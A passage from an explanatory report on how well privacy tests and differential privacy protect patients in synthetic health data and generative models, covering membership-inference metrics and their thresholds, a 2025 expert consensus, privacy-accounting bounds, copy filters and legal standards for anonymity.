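where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table gives this share for an attack that catches 100 of 1,000 members:

| People the attacker searches | Accusations that are right, 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
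|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 50% |

Published tests usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. If a developer reports from such a test that 91% of accusations were right, that figure applies to an attacker who already knew that each target had an even chance of being in the data.

Some attackers do know that much. A trial's entry criteria are usually public, and an employer may know which clinic someone attended and when, which could narrow 100,000 people down to a few thousand. An attacker also may not need to be right most of the time. In the bottom row, an accusation raises the chance that someone is a member from 1% to 9%. An insurer couldn't be certain about anyone on that basis, but it might still charge all 1,090 accused people more, including 990 whose records the hospital never used.

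### Where pass marks come from

The base rate should affect how a hospital sets up its own test. If a generator was trained on n people from a population of N, and an attacker picks targets at random from that population, the expected share of members among the targets is n/N. Khaled El Emam, Lucy Mosquera and Xi Fang argued in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (2022) that the test should use this share, where earlier studies had used half.

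One study tested whether a hospital can estimate an attack's success using only its own training and held-out records. It treated four datasets as entire populations, including COVID-19 cases in Ontario and hospital discharges in Washington State, and trained generators on samples of 5,000 to 25,000 people. A simulated attacker then drew 1,000 people from the whole population and labelled anyone a member of the training set if their record differed from some synthetic record in at most five entries. The attacker's F1 score agreed with the hospital's estimate when the share of members in the hospital's test matched their share of the population. For a generator trained on 5,000 Ontario cases, or 5.5% of that population, the two scores were 0.105 and 0.104. When half of the test records were members, the estimate could be much too high or too low.

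F1 still depends on the share of members, so El Emam and colleagues compare it with the score of an attacker who accuses everybody:

F_max = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

M = (F1 − F_max) / (1 − F_max)

An M of 0 means the attack did the same as guessing that everyone was in the training data, and an M of 1 means it was perfect. They call the risk acceptable if M is at most 0.2, citing earlier researchers who used a 20% improvement over a naive baseline.

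Those researchers, Mendelevitch and Lesh, used 0.2 for a different quantity. In their test, half of the people were members, and the attacker labelled enough people as members to catch at least half of the real ones. They took the share of those labels that were right, subtracted 0.5 and doubled the result. They call anything under 0.2 "very low risk" and give no reason for that threshold.

Both versions of the cut-off can allow serious leaks. Suppose a test has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attacker can name 250 members with certainty. If he also accuses a random third of everyone else, he adds 250 members and 333 non-members. He has then caught half of the members, 60% of his accusations are right, and he scores 0.2 on Mendelevitch and Lesh's measure. For M, in the earlier example of 1,000 members in a population of 100,000, an attacker who named 121 members and made no mistakes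 would have an F1 of 0.216 and an M of 0.2, which passes.

M can also fall when the danger stays the same. An attacker who names 10% of the members and makes no mistakes has an F1 of 0.18 whatever the size of the population. If the members are 1% of the population, M is 0.17. If they are 10%, M is 0, and if they are half, M is −1.45. El Emam and colleagues interpret a negative M as a sign that using the synthetic data makes an attacker less successful, but this attacker has identified a tenth of the members with certainty, which is impossible by accusing everyone.

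They applied M to seven cancer trials, taking the population to be the participants in similar trials. The values ranged from −1.42 to 0.05. The lowest came from a trial that included 773 of the 1,310 people in its population. Guessing that everyone in that population took part scores so well that almost any attack looks harmless by comparison. They advise hospitals that are unsure of the population to use the smaller estimate of its size, as a precaution. For an attack that names a few people correctly, that choice lowers M and makes the data look safer.

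They also suggest penalising a generator during training only when M exceeds 0.2. Developers who did this would be tuning their generators to a threshold that nobody has justified.

Other pass marks are no better justified. Jiang and colleagues accept a nearest-neighbour gap under 0.03, but the gap can be that small even when hundreds of records have been copied. Mendelevitch and Lesh count the real patients whose exact record appears in the synthetic data and is shared by at most four other real patients. They call the risk low if these patients make up less than 1% of the dataset, a threshold they describe as industry best practice. One of their datasets is a registry of 1,072,173 people with breast cancer, so the rule would allow more than 10,000 such patients.

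A more useful pass mark would limit how many members of the training set an attacker could identify while being right at least, say, nine times out of ten. A hospital could estimate this number for the population the attacker would realistically search. Someone would still have to decide how many exposed patients are too many, and that limit should be lower for an HIV cohort than for a general hospital database.

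### The 2025 expert consensus

Pilgram and colleagues tried to settle which tests to use. Between February and November 2024, 13 privacy experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) over three rounds, seeing the group's anonymous scores between rounds. By the end, they agreed on ten of the eleven statements. The exception was a cut-off of 0.2 for the relative F1 score. It got a median rating of 3, meaning the panel was uncertain. El Emam had designed the study with Pilgram, but the panel did not endorse the cut-off he had used.

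| Measure | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Use | The attacker must learn something new about people from the training population, and F1 needs comparing with guessing |
| Attribute inference | Use | The test must compare members with non-members |
| Similarity to real records, on its own | Reject | Closeness doesn't show that anyone can identify a patient |
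| Epsilon, on its own | Reject unless close to 0 | Larger values have no clear meaning for the actual risk |

The panel objected to similarity measures for three reasons besides the technical flaws in distances. A synthetic record may be close to a real one that nobody could link to a person. It may be the nearest match for many patients at once, which is a different risk from being the nearest match for one. And it may match a patient on age, sex and postcode but have the wrong diagnosis, so an attacker who links the two learns something false. The panel rejected similarity only as a measure on its own, so an auditor can still use distances inside a membership-inference attack.

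For attribute inference, the panel considered a leak serious only if the attacker's guesses were good in absolute terms as well as better for members than for non-members. Suppose his guesses about a diagnosis have an AUROC of 0.4 for members and 0.1 for non-members. The difference is large, but both are worse than chance, so he has learned nothing useful. The same difference between 0.9 and 0.6 is a serious leak. Pilgram and colleagues drafted thresholds for these measures but dropped them because the evidence for them did not come from privacy research.

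The panel also agreed that hospitals should state which facts they expect an attacker to know, and should test several synthetic datasets from the same generator as well as the one they plan to release. It advised against testing only people chosen in advance as vulnerable, because someone with a rare age or postcode may have an ordinary diagnosis, and an attacker might then find the record easily but learn little from it. This advice is sound, but the strongest attacks take hours per person, so a hospital that follows it will usually have to run a weaker attack on everyone. It could also run a strong attack on the people who look most exposed, as long as it doesn't treat the others as safe.

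The framework covers tables with one row per person. Pilgram and colleagues think their advice very likely holds for images and text, though measuring the risk there may work differently. A sequence of hospital visits or an ECG is not a single row, so hospitals that generate such data would have to adapt the advice themselves. All the panellists were technical experts, and the study deliberately left out members of the public and of ethics committees. That panel suited a question about measurement, but it could not have decided how much risk patients should accept.

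The panel did not vote on which score to report for an attack. Pilgram and colleagues note that AUROC needs no adjustment for guessing but ignores the consequences of false positives, and they list the choice of score as a question for future research. The ten recommendations do not include reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate or the risk to the most exposed patient. A hospital could therefore follow all ten recommendations, report an AUROC of 0.50 and still publish data that expose ten of its patients.

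## What protects patients before release, and what do the rules require?

Testing can find some leaks before release, but a hospital can also limit what a generator retains about each patient. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee that covers every patient and holds against any attack, including future ones. Other precautions are less demanding but offer no guarantee.

### The guarantee

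Suppose a hospital could train its generator on two datasets that are identical except that only one includes the woman with the transplanted heart. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

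Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. At ε = 0 that person's record has no effect, and at ε = 1 it can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, usually less than one divided by the number of patients.

This limits membership inference directly. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to accuse the woman of being in the training data. The probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate if she was in the data and its false-positive rate if she was not, so

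TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the inequality to the results that would not lead to an accusation gives another limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ)

The attacker can do no better than the lower of the two. If δ is small enough to ignore, these are the most members he could catch:

| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
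| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 1, an insurer searching a population in which 1% of people are members could never be more than about 2.7% sure that a particular person is a member. Zhumagambetov and colleagues cite a 2011 recommendation to set ε at 0.01, 0.1 or at most about 1.1.

The guarantee also covers anything people do with the model later, as long as they don't go back to the real records. A hospital can therefore generate as many synthetic patients as it likes without weakening this protection. However, the guarantee doesn't hide general medical facts, such as which prescriptions suggest HIV.

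### Clipping and noise

During ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that record. Private training changes this step in two ways, which *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) describes for an ECG model.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) clips each patient's gradient in a random batch to a maximum length. With a maximum of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). DP-SGD then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to the total and uses the result to update the model.

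The woman's record is hard to predict, so her gradient would normally be large. After clipping, it can shift the total by at most 1, and noise of about the same size hides that shift. If a thousand patients with high blood pressure push the model in the same direction, their combined push is far larger than the noise, so the model still learns from them.

Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Ahmed (2026), in *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records*, gives a simple way to keep count. If one patient can shift a total by at most Δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, releasing the noisy total costs

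ρ = Δ² / 2σ²

The costs add up, and the sum converts to epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With σ equal to Δ and δ at one in 100,000, a single release gives an ε of 5.3, and two give 7.8. Real training takes thousands of steps, but each step uses only a random fraction of the patients, so it adds much less to ε.

### What a large epsilon means

Developers often settle for an ε between 5 and 10, which by the table above guarantees almost no protection. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that much of the apparent risk at these values comes from expressing the guarantee as a single ε.

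In the single release above, an attacker who wants to know whether the woman's data were in the total has to tell apart two bell curves one standard deviation apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best possible test catches 9.2% of members. The upper limit on that share would be 99.5% if calculated from an ε of 5.3, and 80% even from the smallest ε that correctly describes this release, about 4.4. The three figures describe the same release, so the patients are equally safe in each case.

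Kulynych and colleagues therefore work with the whole curve of true-positive rates against false-positive rates. They prove that the same curve limits singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction of a record. If an attacker could guess someone's diagnosis with probability b without the model, his chance of guessing it with the model is at most the true-positive rate of the best membership attack at a false-positive rate of b. In the example, the model could raise an attacker's chance from 1% to at most 9.2%, even if he already had every other patient's record.

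For state-level data from the 2020 US census, published with an ε of 10.6, the standard conversion allows an attacker's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points, while the more precise accounting allows at most 52. In another case, from SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (June 2026), the worst-case risk falls from 99% to 26%. The more precise accounting also lets a developer add about 20% less noise for the same risk. In one text-classification task, that raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

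A rise of 52 points is still large, so this work doesn't show that an ε of 10 is always acceptable. However, a hospital should publish the noise level and number of training steps along with ε, because ε alone can make the protection look far weaker than it is.

### One recording or one patient

The differential privacy guarantee depends on how much the two datasets being compared differ. Developers often set the difference at one record, such as a single ECG, as the federated ECG autoencoder does. This protects a patient with five ECGs much less, because removing all of them takes five steps, and each step can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. An ε of 1 per ECG becomes 5 for the patient, which raises the limit on a membership inference attack's true-positive rate from 2.7% to 99.3% at a 1% false-positive rate.

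In their *Nature* study, Knolle and colleagues trained diagnostic models on PTB-XL and on mammograms, using differential privacy to protect each record. Patients became less exposed as ε shrank. Many patients had several records, but at most settings no patient's score exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record. At ε = 1, some patients' scores did exceed it. This didn't break the guarantee, which covered each record separately rather than all of a patient's records together.

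In September, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of protection directly in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, looking for harm that can occur without an attacker. They trained models to diagnose patients from their older records, then tested the models on the same patients' later records. Some predictions changed a lot depending on whether the patient's older records had been in the training data. When patients came back with a new condition, models trained on their healthy records were more likely to miss it, though the number of extra missed diagnoses was modest.

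They then retrained the ECG models with differential privacy. With protection for each ECG, a substantial share of patients' later ECGs still showed the effect at ε = 1. With protection for each patient, at most two later ECGs showed the effect in one collection, and none did in the other, which covers 1.8 million patients. The patient-level result held at every ε they tried, up to 1,000.

An ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the good results at that end of the range must come from how clipping and noise work in practice, or from the team's decision to protect patients by keeping only one ECG from each. Discarding the other ECGs also lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the team thinks a better method would lower it less.

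These models diagnose patients and don't generate records. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ECG generator trained with differential privacy.

### What it has cost generators of health records

Early attempts at differentially private training worked poorly. In *Generation of Differentially Private Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records* (2020), the added noise kept a GAN from converging, and the privacy budget ran out before the GAN had trained for as long as the non-private version. The synthetic records became more useful as ε increased from 1 to 30.

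Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records*, trained a GAN for time series on 421 people with chronic kidney disease. To measure usefulness, they trained a classifier on the synthetic patients to recognise diabetes and tested it on real ones:

| Classifier trained on | AUROC on real patients |
|---|---|
| Real records | 0.730 |
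| Synthetic records, no privacy | 0.615 |
| Synthetic records, ε = 50 | 0.577 |
| Synthetic records, ε = 20 | 0.549 |
| Synthetic records, ε = 10 | 0.501 |

At ε = 10 the synthetic records were useless for training a classifier on this task. With so few patients the scores are noisy (the one for real records varied by about 0.12 between runs), and a different kind of private generator scored 0.648, better than the GAN without privacy. Kidney specialists who reviewed a sample of patients without knowing which were real still rated those from the private GAN as more likely to be real than the actual patients, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.29.

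The stated ε probably doesn't cover the published data either. According to the paper, the team applied differential privacy only to the GAN's discriminator, the network that classifies records as real or synthetic. Every synthetic patient also passes through a decoder, which rebuilds records from a compressed form. Going by the paper's description, the decoder was trained on real records without clipping or noise, so it could have memorised some of them.

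Weakening the privacy protection doesn't always restore usefulness. *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* combined several measures into scores for privacy and usefulness. On one cohort, a diffusion model with ε = 1 had the best privacy score (0.973) and the worst usefulness score (0.310). The most useful method, which had no formal protection, scored 0.770 for usefulness. But on another cohort, the same kind of diffusion model was the second least useful even at ε = 100, which adds very little noise. The model may have been a poor fit for small tables.

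Ahmed's generator, published in September 2026, doesn't use neural networks. It adds noise to summaries of the data, such as averages and correlations over time, and draws synthetic patients from normal distributions that match them. Its privacy guarantee covers all of a patient's data, with an ε of 12. All of the noise is normally distributed, so the method of Kulynych and colleagues is easy to apply. It shows that, at a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could identify at most about 40% of members, whereas the limit based on ε alone would be nearly all of them.

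The "real" patients in this test were all simulated, 720 at a time. A classifier trained on the synthetic patients had an average precision of 0.342 at predicting a rare deterioration, against 0.378 for one trained on resampled "real" records and about 0.09 for guessing. The paper's text and main table give different scores for several of the competing methods.

He also planted four copies of one extreme patient in the training data and counted how many synthetic patients came close to it. The share was 1.8% for his own generator and 28.8% for a simpler private generator, although a membership attack on the simpler one had done no better than guessing. The higher share is weak evidence of another leak that an average missed. Four copies of a patient get far weaker protection than one. The paper also describes no comparison run without the planted patient, so the simpler generator may just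 produce a lot of extreme patients.

The loss in quality from differential privacy varies just as much outside health records. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) reports that synthetic heart MRIs became much worse at ε = 1, while in one study diagnostic models tested at other hospitals did almost as well with differential privacy as without it.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that differential privacy would make their intensive-care generators less useful without making them safer, since their attacks already failed on models trained on more than 500 stays. The main paper doesn't train a private version, so the loss of usefulness is a prediction, though the results above make it a reasonable one. The claim about safety is weaker because differential privacy is meant to stop attacks that the team didn't run and to protect the few patients whose risk an average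 hides. Their tests would not have shown either benefit.

They also cite synthetic financial data, generated with a claimed ε of 8, that repeated real names and phone numbers from public filings. One possible explanation is that the same names appeared in many filings, in which case a guarantee for each document would not have protected them.

### Cheaper precautions

Duplicate records make a model more likely to copy its training data. Removing them is the easiest precaution because exact duplicates are easy to find. Five different ECGs from one patient can have a similar effect, but keeping only one means losing data.

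Stopping training early prevents wholesale copying. As Stibbe and colleagues found, it doesn't remove every trace of individual patients.

Training generators on more patients helped protect those patients in nearly every experiment, and it also improves the synthetic data. But a hospital can only recruit so many patients with a rare disease. Federated learning could let several hospitals train one model together without exchanging records. Knolle and colleagues point out in *Nature* that this gives no protection against attacks on the finished model.

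Restricting access matters more. Attackers who had only the synthetic records consistently did worse than those who also had the model, so a hospital that needs to share data should release synthetic records and keep the model private. If it has to offer the model as a service, it should limit what outsiders can enter and what they get back. The scores or embeddings that a service returns can reveal whose records were used in training even when the original data is hidden, as Wang and colleagues found for ECG encoders.

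### Filters that miss copies

Another option is to generate the synthetic data first and then delete anything too similar to a real patient's data. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested such a filter on chest X-rays. It deletes any synthetic X-ray that correlates too strongly with a training image. They built two versions, one that compares full images and one that compares compressed images. The filter works like Dar and colleagues' copy detector, except that its network learned to match X-rays of the same person rather than altered versions of one scan.

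To see whether the filters recognised patients, the team ran real X-rays through them:

| Real X-rays from | Flagged, full images | Flagged, compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other X-rays in the training data | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Patients with none | 84.3% | 76.8% |

The filters flagged people outside the training data about as often as people in it. Most of the flags on training patients were also for the wrong reason. When the team compared each X-ray only with other images of the same person, the filter for compressed images flagged 8.7% of the X-rays.

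They then prompted the generator with descriptions from its own training data, which makes copying more likely. Of 100,000 synthetic X-rays, the filter linked 8,656 to the patient whose description had produced them, and let 775 of those through. Some were near-copies with distinctive features that could identify the patient. The team also trained ten filters that differed only in their random starting point. For 72% of the synthetic X-rays, no two of the filters for compressed images picked the same training patient as the closest match.

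This is strong evidence against these filters, though perhaps not against filtering in general. The threshold was supposed to flag about 5% of X-rays from new patients. Dar and colleagues calibrated their detector the same way and came close to that rate, so something specific to this filter may have gone wrong. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on synthetic health records or ECGs.

Filters are also hard to combine with differential privacy. Filtering uses the real records again to decide what to delete, and the original guarantee doesn't cover that use. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that the gaps a filter leaves can reveal the patients it was meant to protect.

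### What the law means by anonymous

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so a hospital that calls its synthetic data or model anonymous is claiming that the law no longer applies to that data or model.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if nobody can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used. Under the regulation's recitals, whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost, time and technology involved, and singling a person out counts as identification. The recitals don't specify an acceptable probability of identification.

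The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this standard to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. The opinion lists resistance to membership inference and reconstruction among the evidence to consider, along with the developer's training choices, such as differential privacy. It doesn't set a threshold for "insignificant".

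HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify records. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, if it knows of no way to identify someone from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identification is "very small", which the rule doesn't define in numbers. Zhumagambetov and colleagues note that data without the 18 identifiers are exempt from HIPAA's restrictions but not necessarily anonymous. For example, the list covers biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints but doesn't mention ECGs, although Macierzanka and colleagues could often identify a person from a single heartbeat.

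In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office published new guidance on anonymisation in March 2025. The test is whether the chance of identifying someone is "sufficiently remote". To judge this, the guidance suggests imagining a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge and uses public sources. Most attackers in the studies above know far more, since they already hold the target's record. A generator could therefore pass the British test and still be vulnerable to a strong membership attack.

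Singapore and South Korea have written guidance specifically about synthetic data. Singapore's data protection commission proposed a five-step guide in July 2024, in which an organisation measures the risk of re-identification after generating the data and then manages any remaining risk. South Korea's commission published a guide in December 2024 that tells organisations to check both the safety and the usefulness of synthetic data before using them.

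The closest thing to a numerical test is the European Medicines Agency's recommended maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 for published clinical trial reports. That is about the chance of picking the right person from eleven whose records look alike. The agency set this limit for anonymised documents, not generators, but the calculation by Kulynych and colleagues produces a probability that a regulator could at least compare with it.

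*A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* reports that some drug regulators prefer to keep synthetic patient data accurate and control who can see them, while others want formal privacy measures with thresholds that can vary by region. Nanevski and colleagues write that measures capturing everything that matters legally are still being researched.

### Foresight

The largest release decision so far depended more on access and permission than on any privacy measurement. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's record, on de-identified health records of about 57 million people in England. The records and the model stayed inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, and only approved researchers could use the model, for work related to Covid-19.

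In June 2025, NHS England paused the project after a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that researchers had trained an AI model, without the committee's knowledge, on GP records that practices had shared for pandemic research. The complaint was about whether the researchers had permission to use the data, and nobody had shown that the model leaked any of it.

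Differential privacy would not have answered that complaint, because it limits what a model reveals but doesn't address whether patients agreed to the training. European regulators also treat these questions separately. According to Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use. The developer can still face penalties for the training.
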